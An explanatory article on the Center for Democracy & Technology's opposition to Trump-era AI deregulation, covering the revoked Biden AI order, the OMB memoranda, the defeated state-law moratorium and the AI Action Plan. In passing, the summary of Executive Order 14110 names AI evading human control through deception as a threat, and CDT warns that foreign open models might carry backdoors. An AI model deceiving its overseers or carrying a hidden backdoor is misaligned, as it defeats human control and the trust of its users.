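# The Center for Democracy & Technology against federal AI deregulation and the preemption of state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

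## The revocation of the Biden AI order and CDT's response, January to April 2025

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is an American nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital policy. In 2025 and 2026 it argued with the second Trump administration over how far the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and whether states could keep regulating it if the federal government did not. The dispute began on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It moved that spring to a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws (the moratorium), in July to the administration's AI Action Plan, and from November to further attempts to override state law.

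CDT is a nonpartisan group founded in 1994, according to the Packard Foundation's page *Center for Democracy and Technology*. The page lists two general-support grants from the foundation to CDT, $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025. CDT's *Financials* page reports unaudited US income of about $10.5 million for 2024, with more than half from foundations and about a quarter from corporations. CDT states that its funders have no influence over its projects or the content of its work.

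A week after the inauguration, CDT's president and chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told supporters in *What We've Learned in the Last Week* (Givens, 2025) that CDT would defend users' rights and the institutions that protect them, and would also look for common ground with "unexpected partners". CDT's response to the AI order reflected both aims.

### Executive orders and preemption

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Each order requires officials to take or stop some action and cites the authority behind it, according to Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. A president can tell agencies how to use powers they already have, but cannot create new powers over private companies, so an order that reaches companies has to rest on a statute. A later president can revoke the order with a single line, but guidance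 and regulations that agencies issued in the meantime stay in place until someone changes them.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Where Congress has not legislated, state law usually stands.

In 2025 Congress had no general framework for AI, though many federal statutes applied to it as they apply to anything else. Congress still has none, as GovCIO Media reported in *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* in June 2026. The Trump administration complains that this gap has produced a patchwork of state laws. The gap also left Biden's AI policy resting mostly on an executive order, which his successor could revoke in a day. After the revocation, new rules for private companies were likely to come from the states, so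 preemption came to matter a great deal to CDT.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles and a long series of tasks with deadlines, most of them for the government itself. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, had 270 days to write guidelines for building AI systems safely and for red-teaming them, which means deliberately attacking them to find flaws. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and at least annually after that.

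The order also led the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue two memoranda, one on how federal agencies use AI (M-24-10, March 2024) and one on how they buy it (M-24-18, October 2024).

Section 4.2 applied to private companies and relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons and evading human control through deception.

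Such a company had to tell the government, "on an ongoing basis", about its training plans and the security around them. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how it protected them, and the model's results in red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. The section did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

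### The two orders of January 2025

Executive Order 14148, in the Federal Register (2025), revoked 78 Biden-era actions, including the AI order, which takes up one line as item (ggg). Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI. Section 3 directed two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, one of which dealt with AI. The order left in place two other Biden orders with AI provisions, on data centres and on cybersecurity, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

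Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening paragraph says it revokes existing AI policies, but its operative sections revoke none and refer to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked. The order required officials to identify earlier agency actions that stood in the way of American AI "dominance", so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda and the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

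Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and one of his supporters' complaints was the order's effect on business. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had warned in 2024 that "onerous regulations" would hold back American firms while China advanced, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told followers in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that most of AI's problems call for faster innovation. Others in the industry were less certain. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, thought the order was too long, but he strongly agreed with some of it and would not name a harmful part.

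Little evidence supports this complaint. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) responded that there was no evidence that basic reporting and transparency had slowed the spread of AI. Federal use of AI grew while the order was in force. The trade publication MeriTalk reported more than 1,700 federal uses at the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier, though better record-keeping may explain some of the rise.

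The complaint about authority is stronger. R Street, a free-market think tank, argued that Biden had stretched executive power well past its statutory limits, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law for his order to carry out. It objected in particular to his use of the Defense Production Act, a law meant to encourage production. It also wanted Congress to decide whether the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, should exist.

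The Commerce Department had already justified the reporting duty in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can supply the national defence, and manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already build AI models into their products. That is a respectable basis for asking companies what they are building and how they have tested it. It would be a much weaker basis for telling them to change or withhold a model, but the order did not do that.

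### What CDT said

CDT opposed the revocation in mild terms. In her statement to MeriTalk, Givens defended the order's "whole-of-government approach" and noted that agencies had spent a lot of time on guidance that supported adopting AI while respecting people's rights and safety. She added that it was in everyone's interest to keep adopting AI responsibly, with or without the order. She went further in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying, "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." The agencies had written their reports and recommendations, and anyone could build on them.

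Other groups were much harsher. EPIC called the removal of the safeguards irresponsible. Nicole Gill said in Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump's Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025) that the repeal had removed protections against AI fraud and against discrimination in housing and criminal justice. That overstates what an executive order does, since the statutes against fraud and discrimination remained in force, as did the agencies' guidance for the moment.

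Givens erred in the other direction. "Completed" describes most of the order, since by the end of 2024 the Biden administration was reporting that agencies had met their goals, apart from a few deadlines in 2025, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*. But it does not describe the duty on developers, which had no end date and was still in force on the morning of 20 January. The Commerce Department had sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed adding quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had submitted seven reports showing no changes. The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, published the day after the revocation, Frazier (2025)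 listed the loss of such mechanisms for testing frontier models (the most capable ones) as one of the revocation's main effects.

It is hard to judge how much the public lost, because the exchanges were confidential and little is known about how they worked. The legal authority for them also survives, since it comes from the Defense Production Act and not from Biden's order. But the need for the information did not end in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days of access to certain frontier models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110. The new scheme is voluntary, and the Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline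 to take part.

### The argument from Trump's first term

Givens's other argument was that Biden had built on themes from Trump's own first term. Two orders bear this out in part.

Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), made it federal policy to foster public trust in AI and to protect civil liberties and privacy in its use. It also gave NIST 180 days to plan the government's part in writing technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020) covered the government's own systems in more detail. It set nine principles, including that agencies' AI should be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. Each agency had to list its uses of AI every year and publish the list as far as practicable. It also had to plan to fix or retire any system that did not meet the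 order's terms. OMB was to issue policy guidance, and Biden's 2024 memoranda served much the same purpose. They kept the inventories and the rule that agencies must shut down systems that fail.

R Street read the same years quite differently. It quoted the guidance on private-sector regulation that OMB issued in January 2020 under the first of these orders. In that guidance, OMB told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" and to consider "forbearing from new regulations". OMB also asked them to look at burdensome and duplicative state AI laws, five years before the moratorium.

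Biden continued Trump's policy on how the government should run its own AI and on the role of NIST, but not on how it should treat private developers. Neither of Trump's first-term orders contains anything like the reporting duty in section 4.2 of Biden's order. Givens's argument was therefore a good reason to keep the OMB memoranda, but not the whole order.

That is close to what CDT asked for. In her letter of 27 January, Givens noted that the administration had chosen to review and revise the OMB guidance and Biden's national security memorandum on AI, "rather than scrap altogether". She wrote that CDT was arguing for keeping both, along with NIST's work on AI testing and risk management. She did not mention the reporting duty. CDT repeated much of this in formal comments to the White House in March.

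### The OMB memoranda of April 2025

OMB dated its replacement memos 3 April, about ten days past the deadline. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and M-25-22 covers purchasing. The administration presented them as a break with the past. In the White House announcement (2025), the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI. FedScoop, in *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, and Brookings, in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), both compared the memos with their predecessors and found less change than the administration had suggested.

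| | Biden memoranda, 2024 | Trump memoranda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky uses of AI | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Duties for those uses | Testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring, a route to human intervention | Essentially the same |
| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | One year from issue, in April 2026 |
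| Waivers | Available | Available, with explicit public disclosure |
| Uses presumed risky | Include election integrity and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent | Omit those two; keep critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification |
| Chief AI officers and public inventories | Required | Required |
| Purchasing | Competition among vendors, management of risk | The same, with a preference for American AI and a bar on vendors training commercial models on non-public government data without consent |

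The April memoranda also dropped the emphasis on algorithmic bias and environmental effects, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, saw a larger loss. She writes in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* that the new memorandum on use gives up the Biden administration's ambition to create a market for trustworthy AI through government purchasing. Both the Biden and Trump memoranda exempt national security systems, as Thomson Reuters noted in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025), so the April documents did not settle CDT's separate request about Biden's national security memorandum.

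Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, responded fairly warmly to the memoranda. He told IAPP that they were "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place" and that agencies had no reason to throw out their earlier work. He thought the single high-impact category would be easier to apply because agencies now make one decision about each system instead of two. He also expected the rules to influence companies that want to sell to the government. Brookings was more cautious about that influence, noting that OMB memoranda bind agencies and apply to vendors only when the requirements are included in their contracts.

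Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the guidance kept the core requirements "on paper", but that nobody yet knew how faithfully agencies would follow it. His main concern was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the group Trump had set up to cut federal spending and staff. Press reports alleged that DOGE was feeding sensitive data into AI systems and using AI to help decide which federal employees should keep their jobs. Anex-Ries saw a "clear tension" between those reports and the aims of the memoranda. OMB did not immediately reply when FedScoop asked how the guidance would apply to DOGE.

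The new deadline made his worry more justified than the wording of the safeguards alone would suggest. Under Biden's memorandum, agencies should already have stopped any risky use of AI that lacked the required tests and assessments. M-25-21 reset the deadline, so for the rest of 2025 an agency could run such a system without having documented any of them and still comply.

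## The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, May to July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of Trump's tax and spending agenda. CDT opposed every version of the ban, and on 1 July the Senate struck it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

### The text of Section 43201(c)

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace ageing computer systems with commercial AI. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the moratorium, in subsection (c), as the House passed it. For ten years from enactment, no state or local government could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".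 The ban covered laws already in force and any passed during the decade.

The term "automated decision system" gave the ban much of its reach. The bill defined it as any computational process that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple result, such as a score or a recommendation, that replaces human decisions or materially influences them. This definition would cover a credit score built on ordinary statistics.

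A "rule of construction" then let states go on enforcing some laws, including those meant to speed the adoption of AI, any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and generally applicable laws, which treat AI the same as other systems that do a comparable job. States could still impose requirements on an AI system's design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability through such generally applicable laws. In *Policy analysis*, for IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan concluded that the ban would affect laws that single out AI, such as Colorado's AI Act, but thought it might not affect technology-neutral laws on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy.

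The proposed federal ban would probably have blocked only part of the Illinois Human Rights Act. HB 3773, enacted in August 2024, amended the Act to bar employers from using AI in employment decisions where it causes discrimination, and to require them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) rated the amendment likely to be preempted because it restricts AI specifically and requires disclosures about it. The Act's older, general ban on job discrimination would probably have survived, since it applies equally to discrimination by algorithms and by managers. Haykel also expected a New Hampshire law to survive. It forbids state agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public, and does not appear to regulate AI in interstate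 commerce.

### Reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, where they held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, but under the Byrd rule any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. If the objection is upheld, the provision is struck out unless 60 senators vote to waive the ruling.

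The $500 million for Commerce linked the moratorium to the budget. Zweifel-Keegan thought the House committee was preparing to argue that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so hinder the department's modernisation. He expected critics to find this argument contrived.

One of those critics, Travis Hall, CDT's director for state engagement, told Gross in *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years* that legislators would struggle to justify putting the moratorium in a bill about updating old IT systems. On 20 May CDT published his post *Throw the AI Regulations Ban Out With the Byrd Bath Water*. "Byrd bath" is the Senate's nickname for the parliamentarian's review. Haykel cites the post when she notes that some lawmakers already planned to bring the idea back in separate legislation. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, also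 found the House text clearly incompatible with the rules of reconciliation.

Hall was probably right about the House text. But the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision before the parliamentarian ruled, and the new version passed her review.

### The Senate versions and the broadband money

IAPP reported that the House passed its bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Before the vote, Republicans had narrowed the committee's draft by adding the words about interstate commerce and the exemption for criminal penalties.

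On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released a version that replaced the direct ban with a funding condition. A state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states $42.45 billion for internet access. The June text also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, according to Haykel.

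The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the Senate version, which Inside Global Tech (2025) called a surprise move. Axios (2025) reported that she cleared it because the Congressional Budget Office now estimated that parts of the section would have a small budgetary effect.

Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would be risking. Cruz's committee said the pause was voluntary and bound only states that chose to take part of a new $500 million fund, according to a Broadband Breakfast report carried by longform.social. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that this $500 million, or 1.2% of the program, could put all $42.45 billion under the moratorium. On her reading, the bill would let the federal agency in charge of BEAD withdraw money it had already committed to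 the states, and the new conditions would attach when the agency committed the money again.

The wording gave Cantwell some support. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that the revised text applied the pause to states receiving BEAD money committed "on or after the date of enactment", which would include money withdrawn and committed again. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) listed the effect on existing BEAD funds as an unresolved Byrd rule problem. IAPP, citing Politico, reported that MacDonough asked the committee to clarify which sum was at stake.

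CDT's Eric Null objected to the condition regardless of how much money it covered. He argued in the newsletter *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) that it would force states to choose between getting communities online and protecting residents from AI harms for ten years. That was a fair description if Cantwell read the condition correctly, and few states could have afforded to refuse the money. If Cruz was right, a state could have kept its laws by giving up a share of a much smaller fund. Null overstated the effect when he added that AI companies in states that took the money would not be accountable under state or federal law, since federal statutes on discrimination and deceptive business practices would still have applied to them.

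Cruz still needed votes, so he negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn had said in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace state protections. She was referring to a Tennessee law that protects artists from AI copies of their voices and images. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children, artists and workers, according to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). The consumer group said the new language "fixes nothing".

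Blackburn then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment with Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

### The coalition letters and CDT's other arguments

CDT made much of its case in joint letters. Along with about 140 other organisations, including unions, civil rights groups, Mozilla and the school superintendents' association, it signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), sent to the House on 19 May. The signatories argued that Congress had passed no comprehensive protections, that Republican and Democratic states were filling the gap, and that people would adopt AI only if they had reason to trust it. They also noted that the moratorium would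 void state protections against "high-impact" AI, while the administration's own April memorandum on federal use of AI called for such protections.

The second letter that Demand Progress led went to the Senate on 25 June. It repeated most of the first, called the BEAD condition "budgetary blackmail" and said no version of the moratorium was acceptable. Earlier in June, CDT and more than 50 other groups had sent a separate letter on civil rights, warning that automated decision systems often show bias against marginalised communities and that the moratorium could stop states from enforcing their civil rights laws.

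Hall objected mainly to the breadth of the bill's term "automated decision systems". He told The Verge, as reported in PYMNTS's *House Budget Bill’s Moratorium on State AI Laws Could Undo A Range* (2025), that it would cover everything from search results and mapping directions to health diagnoses and risk analyses for criminal sentencing. He counted more than 500 state proposals that the bill would "unequivocally block". The definition is as wide as Hall said. Steve Elkins, a Democratic legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that the ban would probably block the law's rules on profiling, although they never use the words "artificial intelligence". But the bill's exemptions still applied, so some laws covering such systems could survive. "Unequivocally" also became harder to defend after the House added an exemption for criminal penalties, since some proposals, such as those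 on deepfakes, could carry them.

Givens, CDT's chief executive, objected that nothing would replace the state laws. At a retreat that IAPP co-hosted, she called the moratorium a ten-year "free pass" and distinguished it from an attempt to harmonise state rules. Hall had made the same point to Gross in May, saying that the provision differed from earlier technology policy because it came with no federal regulatory structure to displace state law. The one precedent for such a pause, Zweifel-Keegan notes, was a 1998 federal law that barred new state taxes on internet access for an initial three years. But that law covered only taxes, and ten years is a long time to suspend rules on hiring, insurance and elections while waiting for Congress to write its own.

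Ariana Aboulafia, who leads CDT's work on disability rights in technology, wrote *The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities. Here’s How* (2025) with Hall. They cited CDT research finding that automated hiring tools disproportionately screen out disabled applicants. They also described facial recognition that fails on people with facial differences, and tenant-screening scores that count medical debt against applicants. Disabled people are twice as likely as others to have past-due medical debt. Aboulafia and Hall acknowledged that the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, which the moratorium would not have affected, offers some recourse. Their case therefore depends on what state laws add, such as a duty to tell applicants that software is judging them, since people who do not know this are unlikely to sue.

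### "Total immunity" and the exemption for general laws

Both Demand Progress letters called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and claimed that a company would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public even if it deliberately designed an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium in the House, told people who thought it overrode consumer protection law to "read the freaking bill", according to The Washington Times. He said states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* interpreted the exemption the same way. Even Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who opposed the ban, told The Markup (2025) that states could reasonably claim a right to keep enforcing privacy law.

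"Total immunity" was therefore wrong, because federal law would still have applied, the House text kept criminal penalties, and Obernolte's reading allowed ordinary claims of fraud or discrimination. The phrase was even less accurate for the Senate version, which bound only states that took the money.

But the exemption was less secure than Obernolte suggested. The House text joins its three conditions with "and", so an exempt law must meet all of them. Its primary purpose and effect must be to help bring AI into use, it must impose no substantive requirement except under federal or generally applicable law, and any fee it charges must be reasonable. On a literal reading, a consumer protection statute fails the first condition, because nobody wrote it to help AI. R Street and Zweifel-Keegan treated the conditions as separate exemptions, which is surely what the sponsors meant, and a court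 might also have decided that a general statute does not "regulate" AI. Still, a company facing a state lawsuit could have argued for the literal reading. Aboulafia and Hall had grounds for writing that the draft appeared to endanger general laws "despite claims to the contrary".

The letters also made an argument that applies even if general laws survived. The signatories wrote that the moratorium would often make it "virtually impossible" for state regulators to see enough of an AI system to enforce tort or antidiscrimination law. The moratorium's text supports part of this because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, it would have barred states from imposing "documentation" requirements on AI. An attorney general could still have demanded a company's records in an investigation under a general law, but could not have obtained the results of a bias test that nobody had required the company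 to run. Enforcement would have been harder and slower, though "virtually impossible" is too strong.

### The cost of a patchwork

Supporters of the moratorium worried most about the cost of complying with many different state laws. Omaar, in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, counted more than a thousand AI-related state bills that year. The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025), a centre-left argument for a narrower pause, found that 26 states had already passed AI laws and called the result an "inconsistent jumble". Haykel, whose paper criticizes the moratorium, agreed that a single national rule would spare start-ups and smaller companies high compliance costs.

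The number of bills is a poor measure of that cost, because most bills never become law. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the IAPP retreat that companies had found the patchwork of state privacy laws "manageable" because the laws share concepts, but that differing state rules for frontier models would be "really damaging". His concern is reasonable, since a developer trains one model for the whole country. It would justify a pause on state rules for frontier models, but the moratorium also covered state laws on notices to job applicants and deepfakes in elections. Neither of the two frontier bills that Haykel discusses was in force. California's governor had vetoed one, and New York's was still before the legislature.

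Supporters also said the moratorium would help the United States keep its lead over China and other rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May that light regulation helped explain American success. That success came while states were already passing AI laws, so the argument depends on what future laws might do. Many of the laws Haykel reviewed govern how people use AI, and a notice requirement for Illinois employers seems unlikely to help Chinese developers much.

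Obernolte's better reason for wanting a pause was that he expected state legislatures to resist a federal AI law if every state built its own regime. He blamed them for the failure of a federal privacy law the year before, saying they felt "a creative ownership" over their own frameworks. But a ten-year ban risked leaving the industry with little reason to accept federal rules. Section 43201(c) did not require Congress to write any, and Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who sponsored his state's AI law, doubted that Congress was close to passing adequate protections.

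### What defeated the moratorium

Republican opposition decided the outcome. Democrats held 47 Senate seats, so they needed at least four Republicans to strike the provision. Axios reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked putting broadband grants at risk. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had opposed the provision. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a letter against it from 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also names the House Freedom Caucus as an opponent. The votes of this bloc of hard-line conservatives mattered because the House had to approve the Senate's changes.

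Concerns about child safety led groups that seldom side with CDT's allies to oppose the ban. Common Sense Media (2025) led 77 organisations in a letter to congressional leaders on 21 May. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* opposed the ban from the right, while also criticising the AI laws of California and Colorado. Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

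Blackburn's withdrawal from the compromise did more to defeat the moratorium than any letter opposing it. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* describes momentum behind the five-year version until she backed out. CDT's part was smaller, because a coalition that included Greenpeace USA and large unions was unlikely to move many Republican senators, and the governors and attorneys general could make similar arguments with more authority. CDT and its allies probably helped most by rejecting every version days before the compromise appeared, which made it harder for Cruz to present the new exemptions as a settlement with the critics.

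The 99-1 vote overstates the Senate's opposition to the ban. The Center for American Progress (2025) argues that the ban failed because of how it was drafted to fit the rules of reconciliation, not because almost all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. The think tank had no obvious motive to play down the victory, since its sister organisation had signed the June letter. Cruz's actions support its reading. He voted with the majority after his compromise collapsed (Newser, *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*), and he soon promised to bring the proposal back. Carnegie had thought the defeat might deter lawmakers from reviving the idea soon, but by November House Republican leaders were considering adding it to another bill.

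## The AI Action Plan: what CDT asked for and what it criticised, March to July 2025

In March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared, CDT told the administration what it wanted in the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. The White House published the plan on 23 July, three weeks after the Senate's 99-1 vote against the moratorium. The plan adopted several of CDT's ideas, including support for open models, but also proposed two new ways to put pressure on state AI laws.

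### CDT's requests

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) filed its comments on 14 March. The government's request for ideas drew more than 10,000 responses, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*. CDT started from the principles in Trump's first-term orders and argued that industry and both parties had since accepted them.

CDT wanted NIST to keep writing voluntary standards. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. CDT asked NIST to build on it with help from companies, academics and civil society groups, and to cover existing harms, such as discrimination, as well as the danger of AI-assisted weapons. It also wanted guidance on whether tests measure what they are supposed to. A developer can measure fairness in several ways that give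 different results, and a small business buying an AI tool would find it hard to choose between them.

For the government's own AI, CDT asked for risk assessments, testing before and after deployment, central oversight by chief AI officers, privacy protection, public consultation and disclosure. Agencies would have to notify people affected by a high-risk system and let them appeal. Defendants would learn when AI had produced evidence or leads in their case. CDT also asked the administration to explain how DOGE was using AI.

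Secrecy makes such safeguards harder to apply in national security. CDT wanted intelligence and defence agencies to review their AI inventories, impact assessments and legal memoranda for declassification, and to report regularly to Congress. It also called for an independent body within the executive branch with the expertise and access to examine classified systems.

CDT's proposals for private companies relied on existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would use Section 5 of its founding statute, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, against companies that sell AI systems unfit for their purpose or mislead customers about what their systems can do. Other agencies would issue guidance, adapt their rules and bring cases in their own sectors. CDT did not ask for a licensing system, and the only state rules it mentioned were for state agencies' own use of AI.

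CDT argued that these measures would speed up AI as well as make it safer. It reasoned that people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it to work and to respect their rights, that safeguards create this trust, and that adoption leads to more investment and innovation. CDT cited little direct evidence that safeguards increase adoption, and relied mostly on how widely others had endorsed similar principles.

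The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses part of the same reasoning. It attributes slow adoption in sectors such as healthcare partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, but also to complex regulation. It proposes a "try-first" culture, with regulatory sandboxes where companies can test AI tools quickly if they share the results.

### The case for open models

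CDT also argued at length for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some observers had proposed export controls on them for security reasons. CDT said such controls would amount to a ban on releasing open models, presumably because developers cannot limit a public download to Americans.

Open research had produced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and academics need a model's weights to study how it works. Companies such as Dell and Wells Fargo were starting to use open models for coding and managing internal knowledge. CDT also worried that if everyone relied on a few closed systems, their owners would have too much power over what people could learn and express. If American developers stopped releasing open models, businesses would build on Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's R1. CDT warned that DeepSeek's models repeat government talking points and might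 contain backdoors.

The argument about China is the strongest of these, since an American restriction would not remove a foreign model from the internet. It is weaker for a model more dangerous than anything available abroad, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. CDT allowed for that case by opposing restrictions "at this time" and asking the government to monitor what open models could do in case it needed to restrict them later.

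### How the plan compared with the requests

The plan contains 103 recommended actions, according to *The AI Action Plan* (2025), a largely favourable analysis by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. None of them binds federal agencies, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, but the three executive orders Trump signed the same day do.

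| CDT's request in March | The plan in July | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Support for open models | A "supportive environment", with developers free to decide how they release models | Met |
| The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data | Wider access to private computing and a permanent operating structure | Met on paper, without a budget |
| Better methods for testing AI | Guidelines for agencies, testbeds and meetings at least twice a year | Met |
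| NIST standards that cover current harms | More NIST work on measurement, but the removal of some subjects from its risk framework | Partly met |
| Safeguards for government use | A formal council of chief AI officers and continued use of the public inventory, but nothing on notice, appeals or DOGE | Partly met |
| Independent oversight of national-security AI | A standard for intelligence agencies on checking their AI, but no independent body | Not met |
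| Enforcement under existing law | A review of past FTC cases for burdens on AI | Largely refused |

Some of CDT's requests made it into the plan. Anthropic and a wholesalers' trade association also found their recommendations there, according to the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*.

CDT's vice president of policy, Samir Jain, called the plan "a missed opportunity" in a statement in Iyer's *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). He praised its support for open models, its work on evaluation and its attention to the security of AI systems. But he said it lacked measures to ensure companies develop and use AI responsibly, and that some provisions were "actively detrimental". He objected to hindering state officials, weakening the NIST framework and having the government act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". He found the plan "highly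 unbalanced", with too much promotion of AI and too little about how it could harm people.

That assessment is fair for the harms CDT works on most, such as discrimination and wrongly denied benefits. It is less fair for catastrophic risks, because the plan has sections on biosecurity, responding to AI failures, and testing frontier models for national security risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who shared Jain's concern about state laws, told Iyer's readers that the plan was ultimately about increasing oversight of AI while avoiding hard rules.

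### The NIST framework and the FTC review

The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the risk framework. Jain saw "no reason" to delete what he called real risks. The framework is voluntary, so the change would not repeal any company's legal duty. The instruction also did not mention bias or discrimination by name, so NIST could in principle keep its guidance on both. But companies use the framework to decide what to test for. In March CDT had asked NIST to give more attention to discrimination, and staff under orders to remove DEI were unlikely to do so.

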